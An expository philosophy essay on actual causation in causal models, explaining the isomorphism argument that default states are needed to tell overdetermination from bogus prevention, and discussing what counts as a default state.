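# The isomorphism argument for default states in causal models, and causation without defaults

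## Causal models and the test for what caused what

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one caused the other, such as the throw of a rock and the breaking of a window. Philosophers and computer scientists often study it with causal models, which are sets of variables and equations recording what depends on what. Two stories raise a puzzle for these models. In the first, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window. The rocks arrive together, either would have been enough, and the window shatters. Intuitively, both throws are causes. In the second, an assassin means to poison a king's coffee but decides against it at the last minute. A bodyguard, who compulsively puts antidote in the coffee every morning, has already done so, and the king lives. Most people deny that the antidote caused his survival, since there was no poison for it to work on. Yet McDonald points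 out in *Essential Structure for Causal Models* that the same model fits both stories: the equation Z = max(X, Y), with all three variables at 1. Y = 1 represents Billy's throw in the first story and the bodyguard's antidote in the second. The philosopher Ned Hall and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern conclude that a theory of causation must also say which states are defaults (roughly, the states things are in when nothing is happening to them). The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer instead attribute the problem to the choice of model.

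### What a causal model contains

A causal model consists of variables and equations, with one equation for each dependent variable that determines its value from the values of other variables. Each variable represents something that could have gone more than one way, and its values represent those possibilities. The dependent variables are called endogenous, and the others, whose values are set outside the model, are called exogenous. In the window story, X (whether Suzy throws) and Y (whether Billy throws) are exogenous, and Z (whether the window shatters) is endogenous. Writers on these puzzles mostly use acyclic models, in which no variable depends on itself, either directly or through other variables. In an acyclic model, the exogenous values and the equations determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

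Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign in these equations to an assignment statement in a programming language because, unlike in algebra, the right-hand side determines the left and not the reverse. Low air pressure makes a barometer read low, and pushing the needle up does not raise the pressure, so the pressure goes on the right of the equation and the reading on the left. Read this way, Z = max(X, Y) combines four claims about what the window would do, one for each combination of throws.

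An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing the variable's equation with that value and leaving the other equations unchanged. When the equations are solved again, the values of downstream variables may change, but those of upstream variables do not, because nothing in their equations has changed.

The numbers 0 and 1 are only labels. In the king's story, X = 1 means that the assassin does *not* poison the coffee. We could just as correctly write P = 1 for the poisoning. The equation then becomes Z = max(1 − P, Y), the actual value of P is 0, and every claim about what would have happened stays the same. People usually write 1 for an event and 0 for its absence, but the formalism doesn't require this. A variable can also have more than two values. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) uses a three-valued variable for whether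 a bomber leaves the detonator alone, pushes it with his right hand, or pushes it with his left.

Equations of this kind express general causal knowledge, but the puzzle concerns actual causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the difference with the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer and the actual causation claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year. Suppose that either lightning or an arsonist's match is enough to burn a forest, so that F = max(L, M). Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) stress in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that we cannot tell from that equation alone whether lightning or the match caused a fire, or even whether there was a fire. This is why defining actual causation with causal models isn't circular. The definition uses general causal knowledge and the facts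 of the case to reach a verdict about particular events. McDonald calls a rule for deriving such a verdict a *recipe*.

### Why simple dependence fails

The simplest test is counterfactual dependence, which says that C caused E if E would not have occurred without C. Lawyers call it the but-for test, and the philosopher David Lewis built his 1973 theory of causation on it. It gives the right answer in most ordinary cases but goes wrong when a backup would have brought about E in C's absence.

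Hall presents such cases as neuron diagrams, a device that goes back to Lewis. Each circle is a neuron that either fires or stays silent, and shading marks the ones that fire. A line ending in an arrowhead stimulates the next neuron; a line ending in a small circle inhibits it. A neuron fires if at least one stimulating signal reaches it and no inhibiting signal does. The diagram for early preemption has four neurons. A and C both fire. C stimulates E directly. A stimulates B, which would stimulate E in turn, but C also inhibits B, so B stays silent. Two equations describe the arrangement:

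B = A(1 − C)
E = max(C, B)

Hitchcock's story for this structure has a trainee assassin (C) who shoots a victim (E) while a supervisor stands by, intending (A) to fire (B) if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee doesn't. Preemption is the general name for the pattern, in which one cause produces the effect and thereby stops a backup that would have produced it. Hardly anyone doubts the verdict: the trainee's shot killed the victim, and the supervisor's intention to shoot did not. But if the trainee had held his fire the victim would have died anyway, so the but-for test does not count the shot as a cause. The model gives these values:

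| Setting | A | C | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C set to 0, B held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing either C or A alone leaves E at 1, so we can't use simple dependence to distinguish the killer from the backup.

Lewis's own solution was to let causation run along chains. In the trainee example, the bullet's flight comes between the shot and the death. The bullet would not have been in flight without the shot. If it had vanished in mid-air, the victim would have lived, because the supervisor would already have stood down. Each event in the chain depends on the one before it, and Lewis counted the first and last events in such a chain as cause and effect. Hitchcock objects that this counts too many things as causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and the boulder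 passes overhead. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and he would not have survived without ducking, but it is odd to say that the boulder's fall saved his life.

In a neuron diagram, firing and staying silent are different kinds of state, and shading shows which state each neuron is in. The equations of a causal model represent how the neurons depend on one another, but not this difference, since the value 1, used here for firing, could just as well have been used for silence.

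### Hitchcock's recipe

Hitchcock examines one route of influence at a time and removes interference from the others. A route is a sequence of variables in which each appears in the equation for the next. The method has three steps.

1. Choose a route from the candidate cause to the effect.
2. Find every variable that lies on some other route between the two, and hold it at its actual value.
3. Change the value of the candidate cause and solve the remaining equations. If the effect changes, the route is active.

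The candidate is a cause if at least one route is active. In early preemption there are two routes from C to E, one direct and one through B. To test the direct route, we hold B, which lies off it, at its actual value of 0 and set C to 0. Then E = max(0, 0) = 0, so the effect no longer occurs. The direct route is therefore active, and C is a cause. A non-actual setting of the variables that shows the effect depending on the candidate cause is called a *witness*. Here, the witness has C and B both at 0.

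The only route from A to E runs through B, so no variable lies on another route between them. If A is set to 0, B stays at 0, and C and E stay at 1. The route is therefore inactive, and A is not a cause. The recipe distinguishes A from C, which simple dependence could not do.

The witness for the trainee is the ordinary thought that if neither he nor the supervisor had fired, the victim would have lived. Hitchcock counts this as an advantage over Lewis's chain, which needs the strange supposition that a bullet vanishes in flight. He also points out that nobody has to know beforehand that the trainee's shot kept the supervisor from shooting. The equations show which variables lie between cause and effect, and the test holds those fixed.

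The test also correctly finds that the boulder's fall did not cause the hiker's survival. Let F stand for the fall, D for the duck and S for survival, with D = F and S = max(1 − F, D). On the direct route from F to S, D is held at 1, and the hiker survives with or without the boulder. On the route through D, no variable is held fixed, and the hiker again survives without the boulder, so neither route is active. This result depends on the choice of variables. If we add a variable for the boulder's being a metre from the hiker's head and hold it fixed, a route becomes active. Hitchcock excludes that model as not apt (not suitable for reading off causes), because it requires us to imagine a boulder that never fell hanging in front of the hiker.

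Halpern uses a very small model to show a problem with looking at one route at a time. One variable switches on two others, and either of them is enough for the effect. Suppose one switch turns on two lamps in a room. The light depends on the switch. But testing the route through either lamp leaves the other lamp on, so neither route is active. The recipe therefore does not count the switch as a cause, though even the but-for test correctly does.

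The test also finds no cause in symmetric overdetermination, where the two rocks arrive together. With Y held at its actual value of 1, changing X makes no difference to Z, and the same is true of changing Y with X held at 1. How serious this is depends on how confident one is that both throws are causes. Lewis said that he had no clear intuitions about such cases and set them aside. For readers who want both throws to count, Hitchcock offers a weaker test, which allows a variable off the route to take a non-actual value if the change leaves every later variable on the route as it was. Billy's throw can then be set to 0, since Suzy's rock still breaks the window, and with Billy's throw at 0, whether the window breaks depends on Suzy's throw. The weaker test also solves the problem with the lamps, though Hitchcock grants that it is less intuitive than the first.

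### The Halpern-Pearl recipe

Halpern and Pearl build the more permissive idea in from the start. Their recipe divides the endogenous variables into those on the path of influence, which include the candidate cause and may take in several routes, and those off it. It requires that the candidate and the effect both occurred, and that the candidate contain no idle parts (otherwise dropping a match *and sneezing* would cause the forest fire). The work is in the remaining condition. There must be some setting of the off-path variables, actual or not, that passes two tests:

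(a) With the off-path variables at that setting, changing the candidate removes the effect.

(b) With the candidate at its actual value, the effect still occurs no matter which off-path variables one moves to the new setting and which on-path variables one puts back to their actual values.

Test (a) allows other variables to be changed, and test (b) limits those changes. In the two-rock example, if Billy's throw is set to 0, the window breaks if and only if Suzy throws. Suzy's throw therefore passes both tests, and by symmetry so does Billy's.

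Without (b), the supervisor's intention would count as a cause of death in early preemption. When C is set to 0, E depends on A through B, so A passes (a). But if B is then returned to its actual value of 0, because the supervisor did not in fact shoot, E becomes 0 even though A is still at its actual value of 1, so A fails (b). No other setting lets A pass both (a) and (b), since A affects E only through B and makes no difference when C is 1.

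Halpern and Pearl revised the wording of (b). In a case from Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own. The first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third does. Halpern and Pearl's first version, from 2001, counted the first man's loading as a cause of death because it allowed the supposition that the second man fired and the third did not. The later wording blocks this by also allowing each of these changes to be made separately. If the only change is that the third man does not fire, the prisoner lives whether or not the first man loaded the gun.

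Halpern and Pearl's restriction is still looser than the one in Hitchcock's weaker test. Suppose two people vote for a measure that needs one vote to pass, and a machine counts the votes. Removing the second vote lowers the count from two to one. Hitchcock's weaker test forbids this change because the count lies on the route from the first vote to the result, so neither vote is a cause. Halpern and Pearl's test allows the change because the measure still passes, and it classifies each vote as a cause.

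Halpern's 2015 revision again holds variables only at their actual values, but does not tie the test to a single route. This makes test (b) unnecessary. C is still a cause in early preemption, with B held at 0. The verdict on the two rocks changes, because holding variables at their actual values never makes the window depend on one throw alone. The two throws together are the cause, and each is only part of it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) both work from this version. The first generalises it, and the second uses preemption and overdetermination as its two standard test patterns.

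### What goes into a recipe

All of these recipes take the same two inputs, the equations and the actual values of the variables. Andreas and Guenther (2022) define a causal model as this pair. The recipes don't depend on what the variables stand for. Someone who had the four neurons' equations and values, but didn't know whether they described neurons or assassins, could still work out that C is a cause and A is not.

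Theorists do use judgement earlier, when they choose the variables. Suppose that Suzy's rock shatters the target before Billy's rock gets there. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering again has the equation Z = max(X, Y), and Halpern and Pearl's recipe counts both throws as causes. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for each rock's hitting, where Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. The equations now have the form of early preemption, with Billy's throw in the place of A, and only Suzy's throw is a cause. The recipe's verdict depends only on the model. Halpern and Pearl accept this, and regard it as an advantage that disputes about causes become disputes about which model is better.

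Some newer definitions use more than the two inputs. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, counts seven definitions of actual causation from Andreas and Guenther alone. Some of the earlier ones relied on structure to distinguish early preemption from similar cases. The last three add an input that specifies which value of each variable is the default.

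## The isomorphism argument, premise by premise

The argument for a third input relies on pairs of situations that share a causal model even though people judge their causes differently. "Sharing a model" needs a precise definition because two models can be written differently and still contain the same information.

### When two models are isomorphic

For example, let S = 1 mean that a lamp's switch is on and L = 1 that the lamp is lit, so that L = S. We could instead record whether the lamp is dark, using K = 1 − L, and write K = 1 − S. Both equations give the same information about the lamp, and we can turn one into the other by pairing L = 1 with K = 0 and L = 0 with K = 1.

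An isomorphism is a pairing of this kind for whole models. It matches each variable of one model with exactly one variable of the other, and each value of a variable with exactly one value of its partner, leaving nothing over on either side. Write V′ for the partner of the variable V, and v′ for the partner of the value v. Two conditions must hold:

(a) If the equation for V gives v when its inputs are p, q, …, then the equation for V′ gives v′ when its inputs are p′, q′, ….

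(b) If the actual value of V is v, then the actual value of V′ is v′.

Two models are isomorphic if at least one such pairing exists.

Interventions carry over from one model to the other. If we set V to v in the first model and V′ to v′ in the second, each intervention replaces one equation with a constant. The remaining equations still match, by (a), so their solutions match too. A claim of the form "if these variables had had these values, the effect would not have occurred" is therefore true in one model exactly when its translation is true in the other. Recipes for actual causation consist of such claims, plus facts about actual values and about which variables appear in which equations. All of these translate, so any witness in one model corresponds to a witness in the other, and an event counts as a cause exactly when its partner does.

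This result holds whatever rule a recipe uses to determine what to hold fixed. A recipe could avoid it by treating the numerals themselves as meaningful, for example by allowing only a variable with the value 1 to be a cause or an effect. But then whether the switch caused anything would depend on whether we had used 1 for light or for darkness. A theorist could prevent that by always using 1 for events and 0 for absences, but the equations don't contain that distinction, so it would be a third input.

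### Two rocks and an unneeded antidote

Philosophers call the window story Overdetermination and the king story Bogus Prevention. The table shows what the shared equation, Z = max(X, Y), means in each story, and the first row shows what actually happened.

| X | Y | Z | Overdetermination | Bogus Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both throw; the window shatters | No poison, antidote; the king lives |
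| 1 | 0 | 1 | Only Suzy throws; the window shatters | No poison, no antidote; the king lives |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Only Billy throws; the window shatters | Poison, antidote; the king lives |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither throws; the window stays whole | Poison, no antidote; the king dies |

Halpern and Pearl's recipe counts Billy's throw as a cause because, if Suzy had not thrown, the window would have shattered only if Billy threw. By the same reasoning, it must count the antidote as a cause because, if the assassin had poisoned the coffee, the king would have lived only if the bodyguard had added the antidote. Both claims are true, and the first seems a good reason to count Billy's throw as a cause, but the second seems a poor reason to count the antidote as one, given that nobody poisoned the coffee.

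The other tests also give the same verdict in both stories. Hitchcock's weaker test gives the same results as Halpern and Pearl's. Under the but-for test and Hitchcock's first test, neither Billy's throw nor the antidote is a cause, which is right for the king and, on the common view, wrong for the window. Under Halpern's 2015 version, Billy's throw is only part of a cause, so the antidote must likewise be part of the cause of the king's survival, along with the absence of poison.

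### From a counterexample to a general argument

The antidote case comes from Hiddleston's *Causal Powers* (2005). His own theory distinguishes powers that generate an effect from powers that prevent one. Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007) retells the case as a counterexample to any method, including Hitchcock's own weaker test, that handles overdetermination by giving a variable a non-actual value. Hitchcock pairs it with a story in which two assassins each put a lethal dose in a victim's coffee.

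His equations for the two stories don't look alike. For the two assassins he has D = max(A, B), where A and B are the two poisonings, D is the victim's death, and all three variables are at 1. For the antidote he has D = A(1 − B), where A is now the poisoning, B is the antidote, and the actual values are A = 0, B = 1 and D = 0. The match appears when we describe the second story by the poisoning and the death that did not happen. Let A* = 1 − A and S = 1 − D. Then

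S = 1 − (1 − A*)(1 − B) = max(A*, B)

and A*, B and S are all 1.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, makes this relabelling by comparing the antidote case with a forest fire that either lightning or a match is enough to start. The equations are the same, so he concludes that any definition that uses only the equations must give the same answer about the antidote as about the match. This is a much stronger claim than Hiddleston's counterexample supports alone, because it also rules out every repair of the refuted definition that uses only the model. Halpern and Pearl had already gone outside the model by letting the modeller dismiss some suppositions as far-fetched, but Halpern objects that in some of the examples it isn't clear why the supposition in question is more far-fetched than others.

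Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) reaches the same conclusion by a different route. It too describes a threat that never existed, in an example that Halpern retells. Police watch a house through the night, no thieves come, and the family sleeps peacefully. If thieves had come, the family's peace would have depended on the police, but it is odd to say that the police caused the quiet night. Hall's more elaborate examples are neuron diagrams, and they are harder to explain away than the antidote example.

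### Hall's figures 12 and 14

Each diagram has seven neurons. The equations for figure 12 are:

E = A(1 − F)
F = D(1 − B)
D = G + C − GC
B = C

The expression G + C − GC equals 1 if at least one of G and C is 1, so it is equivalent to max(G, C). A and C fire, and G stays silent. C stimulates both D and B. D's signal would make F fire, and F would then stop E from firing, but B inhibits F, so F stays silent and A makes E fire. If C had been silent, D would have been silent too, and nothing would have threatened to stop E from firing. C both starts this threat and removes it, and Hall judges that C did not cause E to fire.

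The equations for figure 14 are:

E = AF
F = D + B − DB
D = G(1 − C)
B = C

Here A, C and G all fire, and E needs signals from both A and F. C stimulates B, which stimulates F, so E fires. G would have made F fire through D, but C inhibits D. This is early preemption with a few more neurons. C corresponds to the trainee assassin who shoots before the supervisor has to, and it is a cause of E.

To see that the models are isomorphic, take figure 12 and record silence in place of firing for three of its neurons: D* = 1 − D, F* = 1 − F and G* = 1 − G. Substituting gives:

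E = A(1 − F) = AF*
F* = 1 − D(1 − B) = 1 − (1 − D*)(1 − B) = D* + B − D*B
D* = 1 − (G + C − GC) = (1 − G)(1 − C) = G*(1 − C)
B = C

Without the stars, these are the equations of figure 14. The actual values match as well, as do the values when C is silent:

| Neuron | Figure 12, actual | Figure 12, C set to 0 | Figure 14, actual | Figure 14, C set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
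| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the rows for D, F and G, the values under figure 14 are those under figure 12 with 0 and 1 swapped. The values in the other rows are the same under both figures.

This pair causes trouble for recipes that partly survive the antidote example. If we hold D at its actual value and set C to 0 in figure 12, D is 1 and B drops to 0, so F fires and E does not. If we do the same in figure 14, D is 0 and B drops to 0, so neither F nor E fires. Hitchcock's first test, Halpern and Pearl's recipe and Halpern's 2015 version therefore all count C as a cause in both diagrams. A recipe can avoid counting the antidote as a cause by refusing to set off-route variables to non-actual values, but that restriction does not help here because the witness uses only D's actual value.

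Lewis's chains give the same result without a causal model. In both diagrams, B would not have fired without C, and E would not have fired without B, because by then C has already set D. The but-for test correctly rules out C as a cause in figure 12, but for the same reason it misses the preempting cause in figure 14.

G does nothing in figure 12, but Hall needs it there to match a neuron in the same place in figure 14. A neuron fires only if something stimulates it, so D cannot fire there in C's absence unless another neuron sends it a signal.

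### The premises and the ways out

For either pair, the argument consists of four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Each model is an accurate and apt model of its situation.
2. The two models are isomorphic.
3. What caused what depends only on the equations and actual values of an apt model.
4. One event caused its outcome, and its partner in the other situation did not.

If the models are apt, a correct recipe applies to both. If the models are also isomorphic and the recipe uses only equations and values, it gives the same verdicts for both. But according to the last claim, the true verdicts differ.

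It would be hard to deny that the models are accurate. McDonald defines an accurate model as one where the events it takes as given really happened and every counterfactual it implies is true. The table for the two rocks and the antidote meets both requirements under either reading. McDonald lists three further conditions for aptness that everyone accepts: the values of a variable must exclude one another, they must cover the ways things could have gone, and different variables must stand for distinct events. The models satisfy these too on the usual understanding of the stories, in which, for instance, Suzy could not have thrown a brick.

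Anyone who denies that the models are apt must therefore propose a further condition for aptness. Blanchard and Schaffer do this, and their remedy is to add variables. Such a condition needs a justification beyond avoiding the unwelcome verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock compare the modeller to a lawyer arguing that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer must be able to justify the model, and the other side needs to know what counts as a legitimate objection to it. This reply is harder to make about Hall's diagrams than about the antidote. It's easy to believe that three variables leave out something important about a poisoning, but the models of figures 12 and 14 already have a variable for every neuron. One could still add variables for the signals between the neurons.

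The isomorphism is a matter of algebra, so it can't be disputed. A silent neuron is not the same kind of thing as a firing one, and the relabelling does hide the difference, but anyone who objects on these grounds is asking for information that the equations leave out.

Hall and Halpern accept the models but deny that equations and values are enough, and they propose default states as the missing ingredient. Hiddleston's generative and preventative powers are another possible addition to the equations. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, is more pessimistic. Nappo agrees that the paired situations differ in causal structure, but concludes that no theory in the language of structural equations, with or without defaults, can be a complete account of actual causation. On this view, causal models are still useful for representing dependence.

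The last possible reply is that the verdicts don't differ and people are wrong about one of the cases. McDonald presents the problem as a dilemma between this reply and the claim that an accurate model can still be inapt, and reports that writers in the literature have uniformly chosen the second. She includes defaults in the second option, as an extra requirement on models. Whether defaults belong to the model or to the recipe matters little for the argument, because either way the verdict depends on more than the equations and values.

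### Do the verdicts really differ?

The evidence that the verdicts differ is what people find natural to say. Their judgement about the antidote is much firmer than their judgement about Overdetermination, on which they disagree. Nappo writes that most competent speakers count both throws as causes. Hitchcock says that "most, but not all" people make the same judgement about two poisoners, and cites Lewis as an exception. McDonald calls it natural enough to count both throws as causes, but grants that intuitions are less vivid here than elsewhere. All three report impressions and give no survey figures.

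Some conflict remains even if we give up the claim that each throw is a cause. Billy's throw and the antidote then have the same status, but something broke the window, and the usual fallback is that the two throws did it together. The corresponding claim about the king is that the absence of poison and the presence of antidote together saved him. He would have died if the assassin had added poison and the bodyguard had left out the antidote, just as the window would have survived if neither child had thrown. Yet it still seems wrong to say that the antidote even helped save him. Unclear intuitions about the individual throws therefore weaken the first pair less than one might expect. To remove the conflict completely, one has to deny that the throws even jointly caused the shattering, or accept that the antidote was part of what saved the king.

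Hitchcock relies on the more modest claim that people are more strongly inclined to deny causation in Bogus Prevention than in the case of the two poisoners. A third story suggests that this inclination comes in degrees. Suppose someone has poisoned the coffee and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralise the poison. If X and Y represent the two doses and Z represents survival, the equation is again Z = max(X, Y), and every variable equals 1. Hitchcock thinks people are less ready to call each dose a cause of survival than to call each poisoning a cause of death. He adds that if one dose went in first, it neutralised the poison, and a model with variables for the state of the coffee after each dose would single it out. So people may hesitate partly because they imagine details that the three-variable model omits.

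In Hall's pair, the uncertain verdict is instead the one on figure 12, since almost everyone agrees about preemption, which secures the verdict on figure 14. Hitchcock has a story with the same pattern as figure 12. An assistant bodyguard puts a harmless antidote in the victim's coffee. His friend Buddy then adds poison, which the antidote neutralises, and the victim lives. Buddy would not have added the poison without the antidote, and the two of them staged the episode to win the assistant a promotion. Let T stand for the antidote, P for the poison and S for survival, so that P = T and S = 1 − P(1 − T). If we replace P with R = 1 − P, so that R is 1 when Buddy refrains, the equations become R = 1 − T and S = max(T, R). These equations also describe an assassin whose backup will poison the coffee if the assassin does not, with T for the assassin's poisoning, R for the backup's and S for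 the death. The two stories therefore give Hall's result with three variables instead of seven.

Hitchcock reports that many people say the assistant's antidote did not cause the victim's survival, some say it did, and many have no clear view. He admits that with opinion so divided, the case is hardly a crushing objection to his earlier recipe. His explanation of the negative answer also applies to figure 12. In ordinary prevention, the threat comes from something other than the preventer, but in these cases the supposed preventer is also the source of the threat. If G had fired in figure 12, D would have fired with or without C, so C would have protected E from a threat that C had not created, and E would have depended on C in the ordinary way.

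Each pair, then, combines a firm verdict with a softer one. The firm verdicts are that the antidote did not save the king and that the preempting assassin killed the victim. A defender of equations and values could keep both and give up the softer ones. On Hitchcock's first test, for example, neither throw broke the window, and the assistant saved the victim. This position is consistent but uncomfortable, because it leaves the broken window without any cause among the throws, credits the assistant with a rescue he staged, and has the same trouble as the test with the switch and the two lamps.

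Hall would not regard a list of firm and soft verdicts as settling the matter anyway. He treats intuitions about cases as fallible clues to causal structure, and does not think a theory must fit every one of them. His argument therefore needs only some difference in causal structure between figures 14 and 12 that a theory of causation ought to capture. It does not require the word "cause" to apply to C in figure 14 and fail to apply in figure 12. There is an obvious candidate for the difference. In figure 14 an unbroken series of firings leads from C through B and F to E, whereas in figure 12 every route from C to E passes through F, which doesn't fire, and C only cancels a threat that it created itself. Isomorphic models agree on everything definable from equations and values, so replacing "cause" with a more refined relation defined in those terms would not capture this difference.

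A critic can accept that the diagrams differ and still ask whether the difference is causal. Firing and silence are physically different, but a theory of causation properly ignores many physical differences, such as differences in the colour of Suzy's rock. Hitchcock himself suspects that no single coherent concept underlies our judgements of actual causation, and that several unrelated considerations influence them. If so, the pairs show that equations and values alone can't predict what people will say, and a model of human causal judgement needs a further input. A theory of causation itself needs one only if those judgements reflect something about causation.

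## What a default state is

Hall and Halpern mean different things by a default. For Hall, it is the state a thing is in when nothing is happening to it, and any other state is deviant, such as a neuron's firing when its default is to be silent. For Halpern, defaults concern what is normal or typical. For example, people don't usually put poison in coffee. The two definitions often give the same result, so they are easy to confuse. When they differ, a theory that relies on defaults may give different verdicts depending on which definition we use.

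### What a thing does when nothing acts on it

According to Newton's first law, a body with no force acting on it stays at rest or keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line. His second law describes how a force changes that motion. Maudlin, in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, calls laws with this two-part form "quasi-Newtonian". One part describes a thing's inertial behaviour, and the other gives the conditions under which it departs from that behaviour. When we think about a situation this way, we treat the departures as effects and whatever produces them as causes. The Sun's gravity causes the Earth to orbit instead of moving in a straight line, but it sounds odd to ask what causes an undisturbed particle to stay at rest.

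Maudlin argues that this is how we find causes even when we can't tell what would have happened without them. Suppose that forces act only between particles less than an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) apart. Particle P is at rest and then starts to move, and only particle Q has come that close. The collision with Q must have set P moving. Now suppose that the area is full of devices that track Q's path, each ready to launch an identical particle at P if Q strays. We may not know whether P would have moved without Q, but we are as sure of the cause as before, because P's default was to stay at rest unless something disturbed it, and only Q came close enough to do so.

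We reason about neuron diagrams in the same way. If a neuron fires and only one stimulating signal reached it, that signal made it fire, even if a backup would have made it fire otherwise. Maudlin grants that this is a layman's picture of neurons, and that the inference would fail if neurons sometimes fired with no input.

A default of this kind can depend on the system's earlier state. An undisturbed neuron goes silent whatever it was doing before, but an undisturbed particle keeps its velocity, and a broken window stays broken. To give each variable a single default value, we therefore have to choose a start time. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2018) mentions the simple option of treating the system's state at that time as its default, so that any change is a deviation. This differs from Maudlin's idea when the undisturbed system changes by itself. The movement of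 a clock's hands would count as a deviation, although we would normally look for a cause only if they stopped.

Something in its default state can affect other things, so default states are not always dynamically inert. A silent neuron is both undisturbed and inert, because it sends no signals. But a rock drifting through space with no force on it is following its default motion, and it can still smash whatever it hits.

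### The empty cell in Life

Hall's other clear case is an empty cell in Conway's Game of Life. The game runs in discrete steps on a square grid of cells, each either occupied or empty. An occupied cell stays occupied if two or three of its eight neighbours are occupied, and an empty cell becomes occupied if exactly three are. In every other case the cell is empty at the next step.

Hall takes emptiness to be the default state of a cell in Life, but Maudlin denies that Life has a default state. In his view, an occupied cell has no natural tendency to stay occupied or to become empty. At the fundamental level, the cause of a cell's state is the complete three-by-three pattern centered on it one step earlier. We can't divide that pattern into a part that does nothing and a part that interferes.

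The rules give Hall some support. An empty grid stays empty, whereas a full one is empty a step later. A cell with no occupied neighbours will also be empty at the next step, whatever its current state. If having no occupied neighbours means that nothing is acting on the cell, then the cell reverts to being empty when left alone. Maudlin could reply that an empty neighbourhood is just one of the 512 possible three-by-three patterns, and that calling it the absence of influence assumes what Hall needs to show. He describes a variant in which someone tosses a coin for each of the 512 patterns to decide whether the central cell will be occupied. The reply seems right for that variant, because a single toss determines whether empty regions stay empty.

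Even when a system's rules favour one state, its causal model may not represent this. We can notice that an empty grid stays empty only if we know that emptiness in one cell is the same kind of state as emptiness in the next. An isomorphism between models need not preserve this sameness, because it can swap firing and silence for some neurons and not for others, as the isomorphism between Hall's figures 12 and 14 does.

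### Usual, proper and permitted

Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish several related ideas. They use "default" to mean an assumption we make when we have no further information. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we assume that Tweety flies, and we withdraw the assumption if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A typical feature is also characteristic of a kind, as flight is of birds. "Normal" can mean what happens most often or what ought to happen according to some standard, such as a moral rule, a law, an institution's policy, or the way an organ or machine is supposed to work.

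Halpern and Hitchcock's earlier paper collects several experiments suggesting that people use all of these when they judge causes. Kahneman and Tversky told subjects about a Mr Jones who usually left work at 5:30 but sometimes left early, and was then in an accident. His habits affected which alternatives subjects considered when they thought about its causes. Knobe and Fraser described a department that let administrative assistants take pens but forbade professors to do so. Subjects were more inclined to call it a cause when a professor took a pen than when an assistant did. In a study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, people with different moral views about abortion disagreed about whether poor care for a fetus was abnormal, which could lead them to different judgements about what caused a miscarriage. Hitchcock and Knobe found that standards of proper functioning have a similar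 influence.

These standards can conflict. Most people may break a rule, and most of the parts in a bad batch may be defective. The king's bodyguard puts antidote in the coffee every morning, so adding it is statistically normal for him, but not for people in general, who hardly ever do so. If his employer requires it, leaving it out would violate a norm. If nobody adds anything to the coffee, it contains no antidote. The default value of Y is therefore 1 if we go by his habits or his duties, and 0 if we go by general custom or by what happens when nobody intervenes. Halpern and Hitchcock note that psychologists have asked whether individual or population behaviour matters more, and they leave the question to further research.

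They suggest that people slide so easily between these meanings because we are poor at explicit statistical reasoning. We often rely instead on a script of how a situation should go, and prescriptive norms help to shape the script. This habit can mislead us. Less than a hundred years ago, schools often made left-handed pupils write with their right hands, as if everyone should do what most people do. Our reliance on scripts explains why all the standards affect causal judgements, but not which of them belong in a theory of causation. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave that choice open, and critics object that defaults then become a free parameter.

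Hitchcock notes that deviant states are often events and default states are often absences, but the two distinctions don't always line up. In suffocation, for example, the lack of air is an absence, yet it deviates from the conditions people live in, and a coroner would readily record it as a cause of death.

### A living person and a protected window

Human life is also a problem for defining Hall's notion of a default as the absence of change. We ordinarily treat staying alive as a person's default, which is why we look for a cause of death but not for a cause of being alive on a given day. But a living body changes all the time. Its heart pumps and its cells use oxygen, and the person would die if these changes stopped. One could answer that only the change from alive to dead matters, but that already assumes which description of the body to use.

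The other definition of a thing's default state is what the thing would do if nothing else were around. This works for a Newtonian particle but fails for a person, who would die within minutes in empty space. A person's default is to stay alive given air, warmth and, before long, food. To state it, we have to decide which parts of the surroundings to take for granted, so the definition depends on the idea of normal conditions, which it was supposed to avoid. Maudlin accepts this for everyday causal thinking. He observes that survival depends on so much background activity that we could reasonably ask for several "causes of life" every day. We don't, because bodies are resilient enough in normal conditions that we can safely expect them to survive.

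How we divide a situation into things can also change the default. Maudlin discusses an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott, in which someone catches a cricket ball heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Nearly everyone at first says that the catch didn't prevent the ball from hitting the window. But when McDermott asks whether the catcher or the wall kept the ball from the window, nearly everyone switches to crediting the catcher, since the ball never reached the wall. If a second, infallible catcher replaces the wall, people tend to credit the first catcher straight away.

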